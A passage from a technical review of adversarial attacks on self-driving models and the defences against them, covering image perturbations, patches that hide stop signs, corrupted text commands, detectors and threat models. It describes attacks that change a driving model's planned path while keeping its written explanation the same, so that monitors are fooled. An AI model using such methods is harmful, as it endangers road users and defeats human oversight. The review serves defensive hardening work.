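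CILRS computes steering and speed from the same camera image, so one pattern can corrupt both. A designer could limit how fast the steering command can change, and let a separate system, such as radar-based emergency braking, override the speed command.

### Harm against visibility

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures both how much an attack harms driving and how much it changes the image. Its attack, AFM, edits a compressed version of the image inside an image-generating network instead of changing pixel values directly. AFM needs gradients only from the part of the driving model that turns images into internal features.

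The tested models were TransFuser, which combines camera images with LiDAR data, and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that uses a language model to turn images and instructions into driving actions. The table shows results for SimLingo on recorded daytime frames. An attack succeeded if the altered path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane.

| Attack | Average path shift | Success | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
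|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.8 m | 95% | 0.346 | 0.795 |
| DiffAttack, which uses an image generator | 1.7 m | 60% | 0.110 | 0.939 |
| PerC-AL, which uses colour distance | 2.2 m | 71% | 0.089 | 0.973 |
| AFM | 3.4 m | 87% | 0.074 | 0.961 |

AFM has the lowest LPIPS distance and the second-highest success rate, though PerC-AL does better on SSIM. On TransFuser, AFM succeeded in 88% of ordinary highway scenes and 69% of scenes at busy junctions. But Zeng and colleagues tested each rival attack at only one strength, and a weaker PGD attack might have come closer to AFM on both LPIPS distance and success rate. They also measured visibility with formulas instead of human viewers, and LPIPS poorly predicts whether a person would notice the change in a particular image.

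They then let SimLingo drive ten simulated routes in CARLA while an attack altered one frame in every ten.

| Attack | Route completed | Collisions per route | Off-road rate | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0% | – |
| NCF, which recolours the image | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.184 |
| DiffAttack | 5% | 0.6 | 19% | 0.117 |
| AFM | 17% | 1.5 | 40% | 0.075 |
| PGD | 23% | 2.4 | 16% | 0.525 |
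| Fast gradient sign method | 42% | 2.7 | 15% | 0.594 |

Route completion is a misleading measure of danger here. It was lowest under NCF because the car never set off, but NCF caused no collisions. The car completed more of the route under the fast gradient sign method than under any other attack, but also crashed most often. AFM altered the images least and still caused 1.5 collisions per route, on routes that SimLingo drove perfectly without an attack.

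AFM had more time in the simulation than it would have on a road. It needs about 6.7 seconds per image, but at 30 frames per second, ten frames pass in a third of a second. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it is too slow to alter every frame in real time.

They also describe AFM as close to a black-box attack because its images can fool a model it had no access to. The evidence for this is weak. AFM images made for SimLingo fooled TransFuser only 13% of the time. Those made for TransFuser fooled SimLingo 47% of the time, but all six attacks scored between 45% and 51% in that test. One of the six, NCF, had succeeded in only 7% to 15% of attempts on TransFuser, the model it was designed to fool. SimLingo may therefore have been reacting to almost any change in the image. A test with random noise of similar strength would help to settle this.

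The attack on TransFuser worked even though the LiDAR data was unaltered, so adding a second sensor to the same network does not provide an independent check. A designer could instead compare the finished path with the obstacles that LiDAR detects, and reject the path if they conflict. Since altering one frame in ten was enough to cause crashes, the software should also require several frames to agree before it makes a sharp change of course.

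### The same explanation, a different path

Some driving models write a short explanation of what they are about to do, which a supervisor could read to catch mistakes. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and an explanation, such as that it is keeping its distance from the car ahead. *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the path can become dangerous while the explanation stays the same.

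With white-box access, researchers searched for image changes that altered the planned path but preserved the text explanation. In 52.6% of 154 recorded scenes, a collision-free path became one that led to a collision while the explanation stayed the same word for word. This happened in 35.1% of scenes when the search could alter only a patch of road ahead of the car. Without the requirement to preserve the text, the search produced this result in only 4.5% of scenes, because the explanation usually changed as well.

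Most of the effect comes from requiring the search to preserve the text, which was enough in 48.7% of scenes. Feng and colleagues added a more elaborate method that steers the model's internal values, and this raised the number of such scenes from 75 to 81. Weaker settings of this method scored slightly below 48.7%, so the six extra collisions may be due to chance. The method did preserve more explanations, 89.5% compared with 83.0%.

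Even without an attack, the planned path is hard to predict from the explanation. Across 1,181 unaltered clips, the model gave only 258 different explanations. The most common one appeared in 245 clips, in which the planned distance ranged from 10 m to 208 m. Another language model, given only the explanation, correctly predicted whether the car would stop 84.3% of the time. Always predicting that the car would not stop would have been right 75.5% of the time.

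Feng and colleagues identified these collisions by comparing each planned path with the recorded movements of other road users, who could not react. No simulated car drove these paths. Many of the altered paths may also be too violent to go unnoticed. In a related test, the altered paths averaged 53 m from the originals over the 6.4 seconds. A constant difference in acceleration of about 7.8 m/s², roughly that of emergency braking, would produce this gap. A check on planned acceleration might catch many of these paths, although a search could be set to look for gentler collisions within the check's limit.

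The evidence on visibility is also limited. Each image value could change by at most 0.05 on the network's internal scale, which is about 13/255 if that scale runs from 0 to 1, or 6/255 if it runs from −1 to 1. The limit for the road patch was ten times as large, so the patch could be conspicuous.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a monitor must check the planned path directly. A designer can still use explanations to investigate errors, but an acceptable explanation should never be enough to approve a path.

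### Corrupted commands

Alpamayo also receives text commands. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) left the images unchanged and corrupted these commands with the kinds of errors that typing or speech recognition can introduce. They had only black-box access. They did not measure how visible the changes were, and required only that the command keep its meaning. Anyone reading the commands would notice the misspellings, though there may be nobody reading them in a car.

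In a closed-loop simulator test, the model received a new random corruption of its command each time it ran, with no search for a harmful one. The car strayed further from the reference route than it did with clean commands, for a sustained period, in 72% of 50 clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. The meaning of the model's explanation changed in up to 62% and 44% of clips, respectively. The paper's highest figure, 89%, comes from an open-loop test that tried many corruptions per scene and counted a success if any of them changed the explanation.

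These closed-loop corruptions were random, so they are evidence of ordinary unreliability as well as weakness to attack. Some of the successes may also be due to chance, because simulated runs vary randomly. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation of a run with clean commands, but this does not remove the random variation.

They also tested a simple defence that removes capitals and symbols and matches misspelled words to a short vocabulary. In the open-loop test, it cut the rate at which corruptions changed the overall meaning of the explanation from 83.6% to 42.8% and added almost no delay. They did not test it against an attacker who knew the rules. If the car needs only a few commands, a designer could replace free text with a fixed menu, so that misspelled commands never reach the model.

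### What access to the camera signal means

UniAda, AFM and the Alpamayo study all alter the digital image after the camera has captured it. Feng and colleagues alter it even later, after the software has prepared it for the network. An attacker would have to break into the camera connection or the driving computer to make these changes in a real vehicle. The road patch was also digital, so unlike a printed sign, it did not have to keep working through changes in light, distance or weather.

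An attacker with that much control could replace the whole image, and perhaps send false steering commands. They would have little reason to keep the change faint unless a person or a monitor was checking the images. These results are therefore better evidence of how small a change can make a model fail than of how likely such attacks are.

The assumption also suggests a defence outside the model. If the camera cryptographically signs each frame, the driving computer can reject frames altered in transit. The signature does not protect the image after the check, so the software that prepares the image for the model needs protection too. Keeping the model secret is a weaker safeguard, especially for developers who build on a published network.

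### Retraining the model and cleaning its input

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on Supercombo, the network in the driver-assistance system openpilot. Supercombo estimates the distance to the car ahead, among other tasks. The attacks altered only the part of the image showing that car. The strongest attack, APGD, made Supercombo overestimate the distance by an average of 34 m when the car was less than 20 m away, which could lead the system to accelerate into the car. At longer range, the average error was about 8 m.

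The defences work as follows:

- Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels.
- Randomisation makes random changes such as resizing the image, adding a border or adding noise.
- Diffusion cleaning rebuilds the image with an image generator.
- Adversarial training here uses examples from four attacks, one of which was random noise.

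The table shows average errors, which are negative when the network estimated that the car was closer than it was. Random noise hardly affected the undefended network, so the errors under noise roughly indicate how much accuracy each defence loses on ordinary images.

| Defence | Under APGD, car within 20 m | Under random noise, car at 60–80 m | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 0.1 m | – |
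| Median blurring | 25.6 m | −1.9 m | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 m | −2.6 m | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 m | −24.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion cleaning | 5.0 m | −5.3 m | 1–2 s |
| Adversarial training | 5.8 m | −43.0 m | None |

The three defences that helped most at close range all have serious drawbacks. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 to 60 m while diffusion cleaning processes one image. Randomisation makes distant cars appear much closer than they are, which could cause sudden braking for no reason. Adversarial training seems to do the same, but its figure of −43 m needs checking because the same network's average error at that range was less than 1.5 m under the three other attacks.

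The protection at close range is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues tested the defences on adversarial examples made for the original network, which may not fool a retrained one. Their data suggest that these examples did lose much of their effect, since retraining on random noise alone cut the APGD error from 34.5 m to 7.4 m, almost as much as training on all four attacks, even though noise is a poor substitute for worst-case changes. Image-cleaning defences also need to be tested with a new search for adversarial examples, as the failure of one image-reconstruction defence in *Keep It Real* showed.

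Chen and colleagues also tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on stop signs. Random noise reduced its recall to 63%, while APGD left it at 89%. A good search should do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size, so either the noise was larger or APGD failed. We can therefore learn little from these tests about the detector's worst case.

Under the one-step attack, the detector's recall was 61% without a defence, 94% with diffusion cleaning and 95% with adversarial training on all four attacks. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar internal features for different versions of the same image. It improved the detector's overall score but lowered recall to between 52% and 59%, so the detector missed more stop signs than it did without a defence.

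The distance errors were largest when the car ahead was close, probably because it fills more of the image and gives the attack more pixels to alter. A designer could compare the camera's estimate with radar at close range. For adversarial training, Chen and colleagues suggest choosing or weighting the training images by distance, so that improving the estimates for close cars doesn't worsen them for distant ones.

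### Detecting altered frames

A detector leaves the driving model unchanged and raises an alarm when the model's input looks suspicious. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built one after testing how three attacks affect TransFuser and Interfuser, which also combines cameras with LiDAR. They prepared the attacks without access to either model. Two simulate interference with the camera hardware, which needs no access to the digital signal. In one, sound waves blur the image, and in the other, electromagnetic signals add coloured stripes. The third is digital and adds ghost objects by changing each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

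Both models drove one simulated route of 1,130 m. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. TransFuser scored 100 without an attack. With ghost objects at 4/255, it scored 23 when the attack altered every frame, 1 when it altered every fourth frame and 60 when it altered every eleventh. Blurring every frame reduced the score to 0.1, but blur is easy to see.

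The results show that faint changes can cause crashes in closed-loop driving, but one route is too little to rank the attacks or to conclude that altering every fourth frame is the most dangerous pattern. A single event can change the result a great deal, since a score of 60 means that the car finished the route but hit one vehicle. Interfuser scored 100 under some of the electromagnetic interference, compared with 74 under no attack.

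Interfuser also has a safety controller that limits the model's commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with the smaller losses under attack. Interfuser's lowest score with ghost objects was 35. On the unaltered route, however, the controller made so many unnecessary stops that the car ran out of time after 74% of the distance.

The detector, AD², compares the images from three cameras with overlapping views, and each set of images with the previous one. An altered image may not match the other cameras' images or may change too abruptly. AD² classified all 4,450 test cases correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per case, a negligible delay. However, it had been trained on the same three attacks, though on a different route. Two detectors trained only on normal images caught every blurred image but none with ghost objects. AD² might also miss a faint change of a kind it was not trained on.

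Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² against attackers who knew about it. They argue that such attacks would be difficult because sound waves and electromagnetic signals are hard to control precisely. That argument doesn't apply to the digital attack, where the attacker can set each pixel value exactly. Adaptive searches have broken earlier detectors, so the perfect score is weak evidence that AD² would detect a determined attacker's attempts.

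False alarms may also be a problem. AD² raised none on 1,780 unaltered cases, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At that rate, a car making 20 checks per second would have about two false alarms a minute. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could switch to a backup controller or stop safely after an alarm, but they have not tested either response. A designer could require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but an attack on every eleventh frame would never trigger that rule. Counting alarms over a second or two would catch such an attack, but the car would respond more slowly.

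## Does fooling one component make the vehicle unsafe?

Fooling one component often does not make the vehicle unsafe. A model's wrong output passes through several other pieces of software before it reaches the brakes or steering, and any of them can cancel or enlarge the error. Attacks on road signs provide the best evidence because researchers have tried the same attacks on detectors alone, in a simulated car and on commercial cars.

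### From camera to brakes

In a conventional driving system, a tracker follows each object by linking the object detector's boxes across successive camera frames. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and braking commands.

Many detection errors don't affect the tracker because it usually starts tracking an object only after several detections in a row, and drops it only after a run of misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) includes a tracker that needs four detections in a row to start tracking an object and 40 misses in a row to stop. At 20 frames per second, 40 misses take two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 m.

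Most trackers also use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's position and then moves that estimate only part of the way towards the new detection. Suppose the filter predicts that the car ahead is 20 m away, a detection puts it at 22 m, and the filter gives detections a weight of one-quarter. The estimate then moves to 20.5 m, so a single bad reading has little effect.

A steady drift in an object's detected position is more dangerous because it looks like motion. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on an object shifted its detected position by 0.31 m, then 0.63 m, then 0.91 m as the viewing angle changed. The driving software registered the object as moving into the car's path and braked hard.

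*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that false sensor data shared between cars led to unsafe driving in some runs but not in others. The tracker removed almost all of one very small false shift, and the planner did not react to a false "cut-in" that stayed far enough ahead. In other runs, false data hid a real vehicle and the car crashed at 12 to 14 km/h.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

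A physical sign attack uses a printed patch designed to make a detector miss the sign from many distances and angles. The search for a patch therefore averages the loss over many sizes and positions of the sign. These patches are easy to see, so they are not least-perceptible examples, but a faint change would have to get through the same software.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested five attack-detector pairs. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often the detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then deleted stop-sign detections at those rates in a simulated car. Averaged over the distance ranges, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

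The attacks failed because they didn't work reliably at the distances where the car needed to detect the sign. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. One attack hid the sign 53% of the time on average, but less than 10% of the time at 15 to 20 m, so the tracker had picked up the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71% also overstates what the attack did to the detector. It comes from YOLO v2, an old detector that never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would score about 66%. Between 5 and 20 m, the detector missed the altered sign 33% of the time and the unaltered one 32% of the time.

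Whether an attack causes violations also depends on the car's settings. In a further test at 35 mph, an unimproved attack on the newer YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m, so the car has to recognise the sign while it still looks small and is easier to hide.

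### A search that takes the car into account

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed the search in two ways and called the result SysAdv. Earlier searches gave equal weight to all sign sizes in a range. But a sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the sign appears small for most of a car's approach. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size s is proportional to 1/s², so a 30-pixel sign should get four times the weight of a 60-pixel one.

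SysAdv also restricts the search to the "system-critical range", which runs from the car's minimum braking distance to the farthest point where the detector can find an unaltered sign. Hiding the sign at closer range doesn't help an attacker, because the car could no longer stop in time even if it detected the sign.

The table compares the original attacks with SysAdv. It includes only the speeds at which the car always obeyed an unaltered sign, and each violation rate comes from ten runs.

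| Detector | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical range | Violations, original | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The average violation rate rose from zero to around 70%, while the overall hiding rate rose by only about 20 points. Changing only the sign size gave a violation rate of 20%, and restricting only the distance gave 28%. The rest of the car's software had therefore protected it only from attacks designed without taking that software into account. The attacker had white-box access to the detector, and the researchers did not test a real car.

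The protection does not extend to every object either. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. The original shirt, designed without considering the rest of the car, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a SysAdv version raised this to 82%. They give no collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened without the attack.

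### Stop signs and speed limits on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the same three attack methods on four recent car models from leading US brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made the patches using two public detectors and then tested those patches on the cars. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both. This gave them five functions to attack, and 30 combinations of function, attack method and public detector.

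In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign in every run. The other two combinations, both involving the same car, hid the stop sign in every run. The overall success rate was 7%, whereas the attacks' inventors had reported an average of 52% for transfer to unfamiliar models.

Each combination had only three runs, so a patch that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 70%. But 84 failures in 84 runs make it unlikely that many of the patches work well. The low speed also made the attacks harder. At 5 mph, a car's camera has 22 seconds to spot a sign over the last 50 m, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The tests recorded only what the car displayed to the driver, so even the two successful attacks do not show that a car would have failed to brake.

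### Why sign memory helps against hiding and hurts against false signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues also found that three of the four models keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. They parked the car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three models still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

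They suggest that this sign memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car the attacks fooled has a sign memory, and the only car without one resisted all six patches.

Memory does change what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could memorise it. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates at m independent chances, then

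hidden throughout = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

false sign memorised = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The number of chances, m, is the distance over which the camera can recognise the sign, divided by how far the car travels in the time it needs to memorise it. A car at 30 mph that can recognise a sign from 30 m and memorise it in 0.11 seconds gets about 20 chances.

| Independent chances | 1 | 5 | 20 |
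|---|---|---|---|
| Sign hidden throughout, at 90% per chance | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| False sign memorised, at 10% per chance | 10% | 41% | 88% |

If a vehicle has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, an attack must hide the sign 96.6% of the time at each chance to keep it hidden throughout half of all approaches. An attack that works on most single frames can therefore still usually fail over a whole approach. If the attack needs to fool the detector only once, even a low success rate per frame is usually enough.

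Wang, Xie and colleagues applied these formulas to attacks on public detectors, averaging over several speeds and memory times. One attack hid the sign in 87% of frames, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 45%. For two others, the rate fell from 57% to 7% and from 48% to 5%. The group that developed the first attack also developed a false-sign attack, which worked about a third as often as the first on single frames but had an estimated success rate of 88% against a car with memory.

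Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same view in the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If 20 frames behave like five independent groups, the sign stays hidden 59% of the time instead of 12%, and the false sign succeeds 41% of the time instead of 88%. Success also varies with distance. One of the hiding attacks worked in 75% of frames at 25 to 30 m but only 3% at 15 to 20 m, and one such range where the attack mostly fails can be enough for the car to memorise the sign. The 12% and 88% therefore illustrate how memory works but do not predict results on a real road.

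The same issue affects the simulated stop-sign tests, which deleted detections at random. Real misses probably come in longer runs, and a tracker drops a sign after a long run of misses. The simulation may therefore have understated how often the original attacks would cause a violation.

A designer could require several detections before the car stores a sign, but this makes real signs easier to hide. With 20 independent chances and a requirement of three detections, the false sign's success rate drops from 88% to 32%, while the hiding attack's rises from 12% to 68%. Checking a map or a second sensor before accepting a new sign would be a better way to reject false ones, provided the car still responds to real signs missing from the map.

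A driving model that needs repeated evidence is harder to fool with a brief false sign. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a stop-sign-like pattern on pedestrians' shirts in the CARLA simulator. One pedestrian standing by the road raised the number of stop signs that the driving model SimLingo reported from 10 to 18 per run, but the car never stopped for them in ten runs. The car stopped in five of ten runs when two pedestrians walked alongside it and kept the pattern in view.

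The adversarial pattern may not have caused the car to stop, because the car also stopped in three runs out of ten when the shirts showed an ordinary red flower, and in one when they were plain. These differences could easily be due to chance. Movement had a much clearer effect. Across all shirt designs, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with two walking pedestrians and in none of 70 with two standing still.

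### When do steering errors reach the wheels?

Some driving systems check a model's steering against the planned route. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving systems with adversarial patches placed in scenes in the CARLA simulator. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it off course changed the model's output in two, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

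Both systems have a rule that takes over when the model's planned path points too far from the next GPS target. When the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the cars stayed in their lanes. When they switched off TCP's rule, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. By their analysis, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

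No comparable rule could reject a false reason to stop, because a car must be able to stop anywhere. The steering result also assumes an attacker who cannot alter the GPS signal and did not design the patch around the rule. SysAdv showed how much an attacker can gain by taking such safeguards into account.

Experiments on small vehicles show that a model's steering errors can make a physical vehicle turn the wrong way. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle programmed to drive straight turned left or right according to the adversarial patch on a phone screen in front of it. It completed the whole sequence of turns in both test environments.

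*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on two small robot cars, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3, and took its main measurements on the Yahboom. The researchers altered the camera images digitally while the car followed a track at 1 to 2 m/s. The average steering deviation, in the car's own control units, was 0.02 without an attack, 0.27 under the fast gradient sign method and 0.42 under projected gradient descent.

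PGD also cut the frame rate by 69%, because the car's computer had to calculate the attack. An attacker who computed the perturbation elsewhere would avoid this slowdown. It is doubtful that PGD's search caused the larger deviation, because the attack started from random noise of up to 1 unit per value and then took ten steps of 0.01, which could move each value by only 0.1. Most of the perturbation was therefore noise, and the lower frame rate may have added to the steering error.

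The perturbations were also large. One unit is about 57/255, while the usual budget is 8/255. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure lane departures or collisions, and say that their steering figures are not a direct measure of safety. For example, delaying the camera frames cut the frame rate by 75% but changed the steering by only 0.07, even though a car that reacts late to an obstacle could be in great danger.

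### What should the search maximise?

The largest steering error is not always the most dangerous one. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) searched for black lines on a simulated road that would make a car crash. Knowing only whether the car crashed gives a search little guidance, so they compared three graded measures to use instead. The table shows how often each led to an accident or a lane violation in 600 runs per scenario.

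| What the search maximised | Right turn: collisions | Straight road: collisions | Left turn: entered opposite lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles in one direction | 9.5% | 0% | 81.8% |
| Distance from the normal path | 24.0% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Total absolute difference from normal steering | 95.2% | 7.5% | 99.8% |

The sum of steering angles fails to measure an attack's effect when the car corrects itself. If the car swerves 10° left and then 10° right, the sum is zero, while the total absolute difference is 20°. On the left turn, a successful attack also made the car speed up, which the sum of angles does not measure.

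The absolute steering difference was a better guide than distance from the normal path in all three scenarios, even though distance seems closer to real harm. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, also found that greater path deviation does not always mean greater danger. They searched for coloured rectangles on the road and scored the results with a penalty of 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. When the search could use two rectangles instead of one, the deviation rose by 22% but the average penalty fell by 8%.

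Yang and colleagues had more success when they added two recorded drives to the search, one drifting left and one drifting right. A search based only on the car's normal path can find a pattern that stops working once the car swerves and its view of the road changes. With five rectangles, the added drives raised the path deviation by only 8% but the average penalty by 59%.

If the results are to guide hardening, the search should therefore maximise harm to the whole vehicle over a complete drive. Useful graded measures include how far the car overshoots a stop line, how close it comes to another road user, and how fast it is moving at impact. A minimum-norm search can likewise look for the smallest perturbation that makes the car break a safety limit, rather than the smallest that makes the detector wrong. The test should cover a range of speeds and braking strengths, because in one case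 gentler braking alone raised violations from none to half of all runs.

For a hidden sign, the memory formula can replace full simulation and requires less computation. The search should maximise the product of the success rates across the system-critical range, not their average. Raising the rate at the weakest distance from 10% to 20% doubles the product, while raising another from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth. Extra training images would also help the detector most at the distances where this search makes the most progress. For a false sign, the search should look for the single most convincing moment, and the training images should include many scenes without signs.

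Developers still need to search for perturbations on individual components. A full simulation is slow and usually provides no gradients, so a search through it may miss dangerous perturbations. Boloor's method needed about 1,000 simulated drives per scenario, while Yang and colleagues needed 61 because they ran the gradient search on recorded frames. A developer could likewise use component searches to find many candidate perturbations, replay them in closed-loop simulation, and prioritize the most harmful ones in training.

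## Are barely visible changes the right danger to harden against?

Barely visible changes are probably not the main danger to most vehicles. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag, and heavy rain can hide it without an attacker. Searching for barely visible changes is still worthwhile if the results help predict or prevent other errors, but they help with only some kinds of error.

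### Easier attacks

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by what they can submit to a model and looked for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Only an input that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Any altered version that keeps the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
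| Anything that looks normal to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything with a certain content or function | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

They accept that a less visible change can be easier to deny and work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make the change invisible can usually make a visible one instead. A subtle adversarial stop sign takes expertise to make and may not fool the target car, but anyone can knock a sign over. Signs also blow down, go missing, and appear on T-shirts, so a car has to cope with these cases anyway.

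An attacker can even leave the input unchanged and wait for an ordinary mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". It works better against any defence that lowers clean accuracy, as nearly all current defences do. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel matched with an ordinary network, only two had higher clean accuracy than their match, each by about 0.4 points.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, partly disagrees in the same paper. Attackers can repeat an error that is easy to find, so counting ordinary errors is a poor way to measure security. Goodfellow would choose a model according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison, a hardened network was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

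Resistance to small changes may also do nothing against large ones. Gilmer's group tested a digit classifier by Madry and colleagues that resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, at least a few pixels away from the digit, accuracy fell to 0% although every digit stayed readable. Drawing randomly angled lines across the image, which requires no gradients, caused an error after a median of six tries.

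In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared this research with what attackers do in practice. They found no incident caused by an adversarial example in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. The vast majority were unlike the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

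Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A threat model based on queries but not human time can therefore be wrong about which attack takes less effort.

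Most of this evidence concerns phishing and spam, where attackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. An incident database would also miss an attack that nobody recognised. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated their observation for network intrusion. Known cases were therefore still lacking in 2026, but that is weak evidence about a determined attacker with access to a vehicle's software.

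### When does hiding a change matter?

Hiding a change is worth the effort if a person or a monitor would otherwise step in. Someone will soon report a bag over a stop sign, but an alteration that looks like dirt could stay up for months.

An altered sign only has to look normal to go unreported, so requiring the change to have a small norm is much stricter than what the attacker faces. Human ratings of single images, like those in the SCOOTER study, are a better guide than the norm to which altered signs would go unreported.

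The driver never sees digital changes to the camera signal, but the attacker may still have to get past a software monitor. The attack on Alpamayo left the model's written explanation unchanged, which is good evidence that an attacker can do this. A tester looking for such an attack should therefore limit how much the attack changes what the monitor checks, as well as how much it changes the pixels.

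### Does the nearest error predict errors in noise?

The size of the smallest change that fools a model might show how fragile the model is in general, even if no attacker ever uses such a change. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric reason to expect this for random noise.

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d from an image. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value. If a share μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, then

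d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point that a standard normal value falls below with probability μ. For μ = 1%, it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. An error rate of 1% at that distance implies an error about 24 times closer.

As with the linear scores earlier, random changes mostly cancel out, so very little of the noise moves the image towards the boundary.

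Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors that PGD could find in several image networks. Most of the distances were close to the formula's predictions. For one ImageNet photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

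The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted the formula worst. Its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise predicted, so judging it by that distance would overestimate how well it handles noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without improving in noise. The size of the smallest change that causes an error is therefore a less reliable guide to noise errors in hardened models.

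Whatever the shape of the boundary, if a share μ of noisy copies are errors and μ is below one-half, at least half of all the noisy copies are guaranteed to lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No defence can therefore protect noisy images from small perturbations while leaving many errors in noise, so testing in noise is a quick check on a new defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only masked their gradients, and none improved performance in noise.

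Fog and rain are harder to predict because they change an image in particular directions. At the point (2, 1), the toy score 3a + 4b − 5 has a margin of 1. If fog lowers only a, the model fails after a drop of 5/3, or about 1.67. A second model with the score a − 0.8 is harder to attack at the same point, because its margin is 1.2, but it fails in lighter fog, after a drop of only 1.2.

### Noise, blur, fog and rain

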